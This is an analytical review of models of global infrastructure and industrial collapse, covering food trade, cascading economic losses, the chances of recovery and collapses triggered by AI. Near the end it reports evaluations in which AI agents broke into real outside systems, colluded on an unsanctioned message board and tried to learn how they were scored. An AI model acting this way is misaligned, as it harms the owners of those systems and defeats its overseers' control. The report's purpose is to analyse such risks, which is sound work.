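Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, used the later-year yields from Moersdorf and colleagues to estimate what would happen to food imports. Their model links countries by their 2022 trade in the same four crops. It assumes that if a country's yields fall by 30%, all its exports fall by 30%, and that countries can't find new trading partners.

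They compared infrastructure loss with a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in which 250 weapons put 37 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, far more than the 5 million tonnes that Hochman and colleagues studied. The two cases reduce the typical country's wheat yield by similar amounts but have very different effects on trade:

| | Infrastructure loss | Soot from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
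| Fall in food imports, most countries | 25–50% | 50–100% |
| Groups of countries that trade mainly with each other | Mostly unchanged for wheat | Nearly half of all countries change wheat partners |
| Major wheat exporters | Much the same as today | Only Australia |

Soot cools the high northern latitudes most, which ruins harvests in Canada, Russia and the United States, three of the largest wheat exporters. Losing fertiliser and fuel instead hurts every country to some degree, so trade shrinks but keeps the same pattern.

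The model's export rule makes infrastructure loss look milder than it might be. Take a country that harvests 100 units of grain, uses 60 at home and exports 40. Its exports after a bad harvest depend on who bears the loss:

| Fall in harvest | Exports if all uses shrink equally | Exports if home use comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 30 |
| 25% | 30 | 15 |
| 40% | 24 | 0 |

If the harvest fell by 40%, the model would cut exports by 40%, but a government that put its own people first would stop exporting altogether. If half of home use were animal feed and farmers slaughtered the animals, the country could still export 30 units after the same loss. The rule for sharing a shortage can matter as much as its size, as with rationed electricity in the two-sector economy.

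Jehn and colleagues think export bans are likely and describe their results as the minimum change to expect from lower yields alone. Their model also leaves out the loss of transport. Cargo ships need fuel and working ports, so Jehn and colleagues think infrastructure loss could be the more disruptive catastrophe, although their simulations show the opposite. The model does not include adaptations either, such as fitting sails to ships or making fuel from wood.

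### Passing losses from country to country

Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025), in *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, estimate how an economic loss in one country spreads to the rest. Each country in the model has a capacity, equal to its gross domestic product plus the absolute value of its net exports. The calculation works as follows:

1. One or more countries lose a fraction of their capacity.
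2. Each passes a loss to its trading partners, which depends on the size of that fraction and the value of their trade. The trade itself also shrinks.
3. The partners pass on losses in turn, and can send a smaller one back to the country it came from, but only once for each pair.
4. The process stops when every country has suffered a loss.

A single number, *α*, controls how strongly losses spread. Gajewski and colleagues chose it so that the model, starting from the losses of the United States, would match the 2007–09 recession. They left out countries that gained during those years, because every country in the model loses something.

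They then applied it to a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that kills 33 million people in India and 24 million in Pakistan. The initial losses are 2.7% of India's capacity and 11.6% of Pakistan's, mostly the output of the people killed. The median estimate of the worldwide loss is $812 billion. If each country instead lost 37.5% of its capacity, a combined $1.74 trillion, the worldwide loss would be $4.4 trillion, about two and a half times the initial damage. If other countries could redirect all their trade with India and Pakistan elsewhere, the model would show no further losses.

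The model's estimates are in line with several other cases, including the 2011 floods in Thailand. The floods were an easy test because the target range was broad, from about 0.5% to 1.1% of world output. Two of the other cases were hypothetical crises in Korea, for which the estimates were compared with those of another economic model. The estimates are reasonable as an order of magnitude for a war in one region, but they leave out crop failures from soot and do not cover how long the losses would last.

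Despite its title, the model contains no banks, debts or payment systems. It calculates lost income and how that loss spreads through trade, so it could not represent a country where farms and factories still work but people can no longer pay each other. FEMA's Cold War model did include debt.

The model is also poorly suited to a global catastrophic infrastructure loss. It is useful when damage starts in a few places and spreads. If nearly every country lost its grid on the same day, the analyst would have to enter almost all the damage at the start, and trade could be redirected to few intact countries.

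### Why the separate losses cannot be added

Suppose a country grows 80% of its food and imports the rest, and both its harvest and its imports fall by 40%. The country loses 40% of its food. Adding the two percentages to get 80% would be a mistake, because they apply to different amounts. Adding the fall in world output, measured in dollars, would be a worse mistake, because that figure already includes some of the lost farm income.

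Losses can also overlap, because effects multiply in the equation for yields. For wheat, going from the heaviest use of nitrogen to none cuts the yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39%. Losing both leaves 0.55 × 0.61, or 34%, of the yield, so the loss is 66% rather than the 84% given by adding the two. The trade model shows a similar overlap. When Jehn and colleagues combined nuclear winter with infrastructure loss, many countries lost 70–100% of their food imports, but the total effect was smaller than the sum of the two, since a field already too cold for wheat loses no more yield when the fertiliser runs out.

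In other cases the combined harm exceeds the sum. A region can survive a failed harvest if lorries bring food from elsewhere, or the loss of lorries if the local harvest is good, but it faces famine if it loses both. Diesel creates the same problem. Moersdorf and colleagues reserve it for farms and leave petrol for essential transport, although most heavy lorries also run on diesel. A model that gave the same diesel to hauliers would look just as reasonable on its own, but the two results could not both hold.

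The National Academies point out that hoarding and unrest could worsen the effects of a nuclear war, while cooperation could reduce them. None of the three models of harvests, food trade and income includes these responses, so even a perfect method of combining the models would leave out behaviour that might decide whether people ate.

### Infrastructure that the whole world shares

The network models treat countries as points joined by trade. Some of what countries depend on, however, is abroad, at sea or in orbit. Kallenborn and Willis (2025), in *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, use that name for systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on many countries in several regions. They distinguish three kinds:

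- **Global systems**, such as undersea cables, the GPS satellites and SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks.
- **Services with no ready substitute**, such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which keeps seeds from food crops across the world.
- **Chokepoints**, such as the Suez Canal and the factories in Taiwan that make 92% of the most advanced computer chips.

The connections can be hard to see from within one country. Power companies use GPS time signals to monitor loads and locate faults, so satellite damage could slow grid repairs. A government can order its own utilities to prepare for this, but it has no authority over a canal or factory abroad.

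Short failures of a single asset are usually tolerable. In March 2021 a container ship blocked the Suez Canal for six days and held up an estimated $9.6 billion of trade a day, but other ships could go around Africa. Kallenborn and Willis worry more about several simultaneous failures, which would combine in ways that are hard to predict. They offer a definition and examples but no simulation, so they identify links missing from the other models without measuring them.

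Survivors would not necessarily need the things that matter most to today's economy. A region growing food with oxen could manage without SWIFT or advanced chips. The seed vault contributes almost nothing to daily trade, but it could be valuable to farmers whose hybrid maize no longer grew well. But it stores only samples, and growers would need several seasons to multiply them into enough seed for a country's fields.

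### Which regions would lose least?

The regional review by Jehn and colleagues draws on 152 documents and finds several features that should help a region through an infrastructure loss:

- **Low use of industrial inputs.** Farmers who buy little fertiliser or pesticide have less to lose.
- **Local energy.** Hydropower needs no imported fuel, and people can burn wood or turn it into gas for engines.
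- **Equipment that works without computers.** After Russian cyberattacks, Ukrainian operators could switch their grid to manual control.
- **Distance from conflict.** Countries far from nuclear powers and their allies are less likely to suffer an electromagnetic pulse.

The review's best candidates are Australia and New Zealand, followed by Switzerland and Uruguay, which both have hydropower. This is consistent with the crop model, even though Oceania has some of the largest percentage losses there and Africa the smallest, because a region can lose a large share of its harvest and still have enough to eat. A country that grows three times the food it needs and loses 48% still has more than one and a half times what it needs, while one that grows 80% of its needs and loses 26% is left with 59% of what it needs.

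Low-input farming makes harvests steadier but usually smaller, which leaves less to spare. The review's expectation that low-input regions would maintain their present production is also too optimistic, since even Africa loses about a quarter of its yields in the crop model.

The ranking of countries is less reliable than the list of features. Jehn and colleagues based the ranking partly on how often documents named a country as resilient and partly on their own inferences, including those for Switzerland and Uruguay. They acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, so other countries might do as well if anyone studied them. National averages also hide large differences within countries. A city that depends on daily deliveries could starve even if the country has surplus grain.

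The best location also depends on what causes the loss of industry. New Zealand and Tasmania are in a zone where solar storms are more likely to do damage, and Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. New Zealand makes its own nitrogen fertiliser but has a small industrial base. Australia has more industry but might struggle without imported fuel and medicine.

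These countries are among the most likely sources of a restart inflow for everyone else, but they would need to make and export spare parts as well as surplus food. Jehn and colleagues favour Australia and New Zealand only if they can keep up trade and cooperation, which would be much harder if their usual suppliers had no electricity.

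## Whether survivors could rebuild: the argument that a collapse is permanent

If even one region kept enough industry to make and export spare parts, others could eventually restart theirs. Anyone arguing that a collapse would be permanent has to rule out such help, as well as everything survivors could do for themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. Electricity and the industry that depends on it fail across the world.
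2. No region keeps a working industrial base.
3. Survivors cannot rebuild one with older technology, salvaged materials and the fuels that remain.
4. This stays true for as long as humans could survive, or a later disaster kills them first.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. If each had an even chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of a permanent collapse would be one in sixteen.

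### Could everything fail everywhere?

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that technological progress itself makes a worldwide failure more likely. Suppose that a system needs all of its *N* components, and that component *i* fails in a given year with probability *F_i*, independently of the others. The chance that the system fails is

```
1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2) … (1 − F_N)
```

If a system needs all its components to work, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 3% chance of failing with three components and a 63% chance with a hundred. A family farm once needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and neighbours could lend what was missing. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised chips and remote servers, and a single fault can disable those for every farm at once.

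The formula treats every component as essential and so leaves out substitution, but Manheim has other reasons for concern. Firms invest too little in resilience because a firm that fails bears only its own losses, not those of its customers' customers. Firms may also share a weak point without knowing it. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Moderate investment in safety can add to the danger, because when it makes failures rare, engineers may build several more layers on a weak system before anyone notices the weakness.

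Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because any risk that never shrinks becomes almost certain given unlimited time. Manheim also accepts that the trend would reverse if new technology made all critical systems more robust, if society became rich enough to afford ample backups, or if engineers got much better at finding hidden faults.

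Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse for the Forethought Foundation, asked experts about a pandemic that killed half of humanity but left infrastructure intact. Most thought that critical systems might fail in some regions but were exceedingly unlikely to fail everywhere. A few disagreed, including Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilisation from scratch. Rodriguez adds that it is very hard to think of a catastrophe that would damage every part of the world equally.

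Uneven damage makes it more likely that some region keeps its industry, but does not guarantee it. An island with hydropower might have electricity for decades and then lose it because nobody there can make a turbine bearing. Keeping an industrial base therefore depends on being able to replace equipment as well as feed people. This is Winter's test of viability, applied to the places that escaped the initial damage.

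### Would anyone be left to rebuild?

In an essay on whether the collapse of civilisation could wipe out humanity, Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each would be to cause extinction within about a generation:

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
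| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

These judgements allow for enormous loss of life. If critical systems failed everywhere in the mildest case, Rodriguez expects fighting over supplies to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. The food and goods left in shops and warehouses would last billions of people a year at most, but could last this smaller number from a year to more than a decade. During this "grace period" people could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers already.

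Her main argument is that extinction requires every group of survivors to fail. A population of 100 to 1,000 could be enough to repopulate the Earth. Suppose that 8 million people survive and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out:

| How the survivors are divided | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

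Rodriguez finds a 99% chance of failure implausible for the larger groups. She also points out that the calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance that something killed all of them, such as a disease that reached every continent, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were.

Rodriguez reports that, for these judgements, she spent only five to ten hours researching survival without food, water and power systems, and one or two researching conflict. But the conclusion that some people would survive a loss of infrastructure does not need much precision, since humans lived without any for most of their history. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

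Survivors scattered across a hundred isolated villages are unlikely to die out together, but they would find it harder to rebuild because no single village could support a steelworks.

### Coal, charcoal and scrap

Rodriguez wrote a draft on whether survivors could rebuild in 2019 and 2020, and published it more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. The draft starts from a pessimistic case in which survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming.

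Farming would probably return quickly. People invented it independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects it to reappear within years wherever the climate allows. Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain. Perhaps it needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, but British methods spread so fast that no other country had time to industrialise independently. Historians disagree about whether imperial Rome or Song-dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, came close to industrialising.

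A second industrial revolution would have less accessible fuel, because people have already dug up much of the coal and oil nearest the surface. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on one of the book's chapters, concludes that humanity would probably recover even from losing 99% of its population, though perhaps only after centuries. But MacAskill makes an exception for a world that has used up all its fossil fuels, and cites Dartnell's conclusion that reindustrialising without them would be difficult.

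Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. In 2018 North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. This is good evidence that the coal exists, but weaker evidence that survivors could use it. Today's miners use enormous powered machines, and people with picks would extract far less. The coal would also be of little use to survivors on other continents without ships to carry it. The later a collapse comes, the less coal will be left in such mines.

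Survivors could also make charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and is renewable, but takes a lot of forest. Wind and water could supply some electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. That is a little over half the energy of all kinds that the average American uses in a year (about 90,000 kilowatt-hours) and one and a quarter times what the average European uses (about 40,000). People could live well on much less, but making steel, bricks and cement takes a great deal of heat, which now comes largely from fossil fuels. A shortage of coal would probably slow rebuilding considerably without making it impossible.

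Metals would be easier to get than they were the first time. Miners have already brought them to the surface, and survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities instead of smelting ore. Some salvaged tools would save generations of work. Toolmakers took 200 to 300 years to develop the first precise metal screw threads, but anyone who found a good lead screw (the long threaded rod that guides a lathe) could use it to cut many more screws.

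Rodriguez gives several examples of improvisation. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. These cases show that people can build useful machinery with few resources, but these people had grown up in industrial societies, and the Bosnians didn't have to make the alternators.

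Supplies of salvage also run down, so salvage counts as an input to recovery only if people use it to make tools that can make more tools.

### What people would remember

Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide. Some 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies, and about 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian about preserving the record of civilisation. The librarian drew up a rough plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes. They dropped the plan, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive a nuclear war.

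People can lose a skill even with examples of it in front of them. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Rodriguez answers that neither had the books we have. That is true of the islanders, but for centuries before 1824 European scholars had copies of the Roman architect Vitruvius's work, which describes how to make concrete with lime and volcanic ash, and the skill was still largely lost.

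Skills that are hard to learn from books are most at risk in the first few generations. Most apprentices end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few surpass the teacher and pass on the improvement, but in a small one, perhaps nobody does. Rodriguez therefore expects knowledge to decline until the population grows again.

The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* questions whether the surviving population would grow. It draws on work by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, and by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that population does not automatically rebound. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on population, so a small population might stay small and poor. Rodriguez expects fast growth instead, because soap, latrines and rehydration salts save many lives and are easy to make. The lowest birth rates today are mostly in rich,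 urban societies, so they are weak evidence about how many children farmers would have after a collapse.

Manheim adds that industries discard old equipment and lose old techniques when older workers leave. If the latest system fails, people may be unable to return to the previous one because everything around it has changed. This would make it hard to restore a 1990s factory, but it matters much less for ploughing with oxen, which never depended on the factory. The hard part would be progressing from forges to power stations, which nobody has tried to do with only what survivors would have.

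### A race between recovery and extinction

Even if survivors fail to rebuild for a thousand years, their descendants may succeed. *The Precipice* describes an unrecoverable collapse as one that locks in a world without civilisation, which requires much more than a long delay. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for humans for perhaps 500 million years, and calls that conservative.

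Rodriguez estimates how long rebuilding would take by imagining history run again many times. She assumes that a farming society has the same chance of industrialising every year, which gives an exponential distribution of waiting times. Her best guess for the average wait is 10,000 years. Her pessimistic figure, 90,000 years, supposes that Britain industrialised unusually early, as only one in ten such histories would have done. She then adjusts for the ways in which survivors would differ from the first farmers:

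| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing by the combined figure gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic assumption.

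To get from times to probabilities, Rodriguez compares these with how long humanity might last. A 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the survival record of our genus, *Homo*, to estimate that the risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. The shorter record of our own species shows only that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If recovery and extinction each have constant odds, then

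```
chance that recovery comes first = M / (M + R)
```

where *M* is the average time to extinction and *R* the average time to recovery. Rodriguez's percentages match this formula:

| Average time to recovery | Extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year | Extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 100–3,700 years | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
| Pessimistic, 1,000–33,000 years | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |
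| As long as the first time, 300,000 years | 74% | 4.5% |

She concludes from the 870,000 figure that humanity would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering. This estimate is reasonable for natural disasters, since our ancestors were also few and scattered, but it leaves out new dangers such as engineered diseases that outlast the collapse.

The recovery times are much less secure. Most of the estimated speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls that part of the estimate very speculative. Without it, the combined speed multiplier ranges from about 0.5 to 9, so rebuilding could take nearly twice as long as the first time. The pessimistic average becomes 165,000 years, and the chance of recovery falls to 84%.

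A deeper problem is that the exponential distribution builds in recovery, as the dynamic inoperability model does. If the chance of industrialising is the same every year, people are certain to succeed eventually unless they die out first. The model therefore rules out a population that survives for millions of years without rebuilding.

That result becomes possible if the chance of success falls over time. Suppose survivors have a 20% chance of rebuilding in the first century. If the chance stays at 20% in every later century, they have an 89% chance of succeeding within a thousand years. If it halves each century, because tools rust and books rot, the chance that they ever succeed is only 35%. But the chance could also rise, because the population might grow and people might relearn what they had lost. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

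Rodriguez has since become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. In that case, humanity's descendants would have to wait a long time to rebuild, even if they still had all the books and scrap they needed.

### Recovering more than once

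A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that each civilisation uses up resources, which makes the next recovery harder. Rodriguez, too, thinks there might be enough resources for one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure about many.

Suppose each rebuilt civilisation has an even chance of collapsing again before it becomes secure. If the chance of recovery is 90% after every collapse, humanity has an 82% chance of eventually reaching security. If the chance of recovery is 90% after the first collapse, then 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and finally zero after later ones, the chance of eventually reaching security is 65%. A study that considered only the first recovery would report 90% in both cases.

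Civilisation might also recover in a worse form. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* suggests that the trauma of a catastrophe could make global totalitarianism more likely. It adds that advanced AI could lock in bad values, although losing industry would delay such AI, perhaps long enough for those values to fade first. In a discussion under *Irrecoverable collapse*, the essay's author objects that a totalitarian world government would need advanced technology, which already implies a good deal of recovery. This is correct, but a recovery that ended in a permanent dystopia would still be an existential catastrophe.

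### Judging the long-term harm by poll

In the same cost-effectiveness study (2021), David Denkenberger and three colleagues try to put a number on the harm. They compare spending on preparation for a loss of industry, such as backup radios and instructions for making hand tools, with spending on AI safety. One version of their model uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll, while the other uses estimates by a co-author, Anders Sandberg. For a worldwide loss of industry, the average inputs are:

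| | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of it happening, per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| All three multiplied together | 0.019% | 0.0002% |

The products differ by a factor of about 100, mostly because the two versions disagree about how much preparation would help.

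The 16% figure is the mean answer from an audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. After a presentation on the subject, people chose one of four ranges. About half chose the highest, 10% to 100%, and the researchers recorded each of those answers as 30%. The overall mean would have been about 8.5% if these people had meant 15% on average, and 31% if they had meant 60%.

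Both versions give about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparation than on AI safety. This depends heavily on the researchers' estimate that under $100,000 had been spent on preparation so far. They assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending so far, which makes the next dollar worth about 300 times as much as the thirty-millionth. Once the whole proposed budget had been spent, confidence would fall to 88% in one version and 50% in the other. The AI side of the comparison is also badly out of date, because it adapts a model from 2017.

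The researchers acknowledge that errors in the model would probably lower these confidence levels. Their case for spending a little on a neglected danger is reasonable even if the long-term harm is well below 7%. But the 16% and the 7% are people's judgements about whether survivors would rebuild and what kind of world would follow, not results from simulations of power grids or supply chains.

### When output falls to zero

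*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024) projects 19 indicators, including GDP and trade, to 2075 under five scenarios, such as a world war and a climate disaster. The economy mostly recovers within 25 years of a single catastrophe, but not when several strike close together. The study describes the latter result as a path towards extinction "based on economic decline alone".

The researchers entered both results as assumptions. They based the single catastrophes on the Great Depression, with effects that last about a decade. They gave the combinations negative growth with "minimal rebound" until 2075, and made the decline up to 30% steeper for the worst one. The number of catastrophes needed also depends on how the researchers assume they interact. The study gives this number as two or more in one place and three to five in another, and it rises to five to seven if a second catastrophe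 only doubles the damage.

The study does not model deaths, and it concedes that even its worst scenario does not reach extinction. Deaths can't be inferred from the fall in output. In a town of 1,000 people, suppose each person produces $50,000 a year before a collapse, and the 400 who remain afterwards each grow and eat $500 worth of food a year. Output has fallen by 99.6%, while the population has fallen by 60%. National accounts are supposed to include food that farmers grow for themselves, but if no one is left to count it, recorded output will be zero with 400 people still alive.

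The world has been that poor before. According to the notes to MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, about 84% of people in 1820 lived on less per day than a dollar would buy in the United States in 1985. Humanity was not dying out then, and much of it was about to industrialise.

### Where infrastructure models can help

Researchers can use models of grids, trade and supply chains to test whether a failure would spread worldwide and whether any region would keep its industry. They can also estimate what survivors would have left to rebuild with after the first few years. These models don't cover whether a village could learn metallurgy from a book or whether its descendants would want to learn it.

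Interdependent-infrastructure models are therefore more useful for refuting the argument than for proving it. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of causing infrastructure to fail worldwide. If it does, there is a 30% chance that no region keeps its industry, then a 20% chance that survivors cannot rebuild, and then a 50% chance that they never can. The chance of a permanent collapse is the product of these, 0.3%. If a good regional model cut the 30% to 3%, the total would fall tenfold, here to 0.03%, whatever the survivors' chances of rebuilding. But if a model proved that industry would fail in every region, the first two probabilities would become 100% and the total would rise only to 10%, a figure that depends entirely on two guesses about the survivors.

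Practical trials could improve at least one of those guesses. Denkenberger and his colleagues propose giving untrained people written instructions for making farm tools from scrap, then rewriting any that fail.

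## Collapses triggered by AI

Most models of recovery begin once the disaster is over. The storm passes or the last warhead explodes, and then repair starts. If AI caused the collapse, four things could be different:

- The attack might continue during repairs and adapt to them.
- It might damage software, which is often quick to restore, rather than equipment.
- Services that share an AI model might fail together, and repair might depend on AI or on skills that people have lost.
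- Production might recover after people had lost control of it. This would be an existential catastrophe, but no model of production would register it.

### Attacks that continue during repairs

Suppose that an attack disables half of all working capacity, and that crews repair 80% of what is broken in a month. After a single attack, capacity climbs from 50% to 90% in one month and 98% in two. If the attacks repeat, the system settles into a cycle in which each attack destroys what the last round of repairs restored. If each attack disables a share *h* of working capacity and crews repair a share *m* of the broken capacity between attacks, then

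```
capacity just before each attack = m / (1 − (1 − h)(1 − m))
```

With *h* at 50% and crews always working at the same rate, the results are:

| Attacks per month | Capacity just before an attack | Capacity just after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 44% |
| 2 | 71% | 36% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 13% |

In every row, capacity would return to normal once the attacks stopped, because nothing in this example slows the crews. But in a system with a recovery threshold, a long series of attacks could cause a permanent decline, even if the system would have recovered from any single attack.

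Unlike a storm, an attacker can respond to repairs. If monthly attacks also hampered repair crews, who then fixed only 40% of the damage each month, capacity would swing between 57% and 29%. Defenders adapt too. If they learned to halve the damage from each attack, and repairs stayed at the original rate, capacity would swing between 94% and 71%.

The outcome therefore depends partly on who adapts faster. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in AI capability with the time institutions need to assess each change and respond. If changes come faster than institutions can respond, defenders may fall behind. Safeguards may still be adequate, though, if existing restrictions already cover the new behaviour.

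### Broken software and broken equipment

Engineers can copy a software fix to any number of sites, but a factory has to build every replacement transformer. Suppose an attack disables 1,000 substations. If only the software is damaged and each substation takes one crew half a day to fix, 100 crews can restore them all in five days. If every substation has lost its main transformer and factories can supply 200 extra a year, replacing them takes five years. Doubling the number of crews would halve the time needed to fix the software but would not speed up the supply of transformers.

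Bales (2025) reports in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that the WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service, which did not involve AI, cost £92 million. The loss was serious, but the hospitals still had their buildings, equipment and staff.

A cyberattack can also do physical damage, because software controls pumps and generators. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, reports that US agencies listed equipment damage among the possible results in a warning about attacks on industrial controllers. Even software can be slow to restore if engineers lack a clean copy or can't reach the sites, and an attacker may be able to return if the reinstalled software has the same flaw.

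### Services that fail together

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems that share models, data or instructions may make the same errors at the same time, even if no AI is coordinating them. Backups that look separate can also fail together if they depend on the same communications or information.

Suppose five regions use AI to run their grids, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five grids fail in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. If half of each region's risk comes from a fault in a model that all five use, the chance rises to about 1 in 200. Each region's record would look much the same in both cases, so its operators could easily miss the danger. Because a shared fault can affect every region at once, AI could make fewer mistakes than people, as Bales notes, and still cause larger accidents.

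Shared AI models make it more likely that every region would lose its industry at once, which is one of the premises needed to show that a collapse would be permanent.

Dependence on AI can also make repair harder. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off a faulty AI system but no workable way to operate without it. If the system balances supply and demand on a power grid, switching it off could cause the blackout the operators are trying to prevent. They could run the grid by hand only if enough of them still knew how.

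Those skills could start to disappear before AI takes over the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. Suppose a grid company has 900 operators, spread evenly over 30-year careers, and stops hiring. After 15 years it has 450 operators, and after 30 it has none. As long as the AI works, the loss would not show up in electricity output. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend setting up independent fallback systems, retaining human expertise and regularly testing the switchover.

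### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, knew of about 100 targeted systems (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*).

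The following month, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that this device played a key role in the water attacks. But according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, the activity described in the warning was mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. So there is good evidence that hackers have used AI to target essential services, but not that AI caused the disruption to water supplies.

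The disruption was also limited. Sabin reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, where officials issued boil-water advisories as a precaution. Hackers also reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's overall electricity supply. Security experts told Sabin that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers break in, but had reduced the time and expertise they need. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research showing that AI's hacking abilities were improving.

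During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the testers scored the evaluation.

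*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it did not find that they had tried to hide what they did in these cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

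In another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often if told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can attack outside systems without anyone intending it, and that hundreds of them can join the same attack. They are much weaker evidence about collapse, because none was an attempt to keep an essential service down while people tried to repair it.

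### Small harms that add up

AI might also weaken a society gradually before any collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent AI causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions reduce society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has spread misinformation, expanded surveillance and eroded trust in institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, with the following results:

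1. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, crash.
2. The economic damage causes riots, and distrust and disinformation make it harder to restore order.
3. Errors in AI systems become more serious as conditions change, disrupting health care and communications.
4. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The threshold model shows how such a process could work. As losses slowly rise relative to repairs, a smaller shock is enough to cause permanent collapse.

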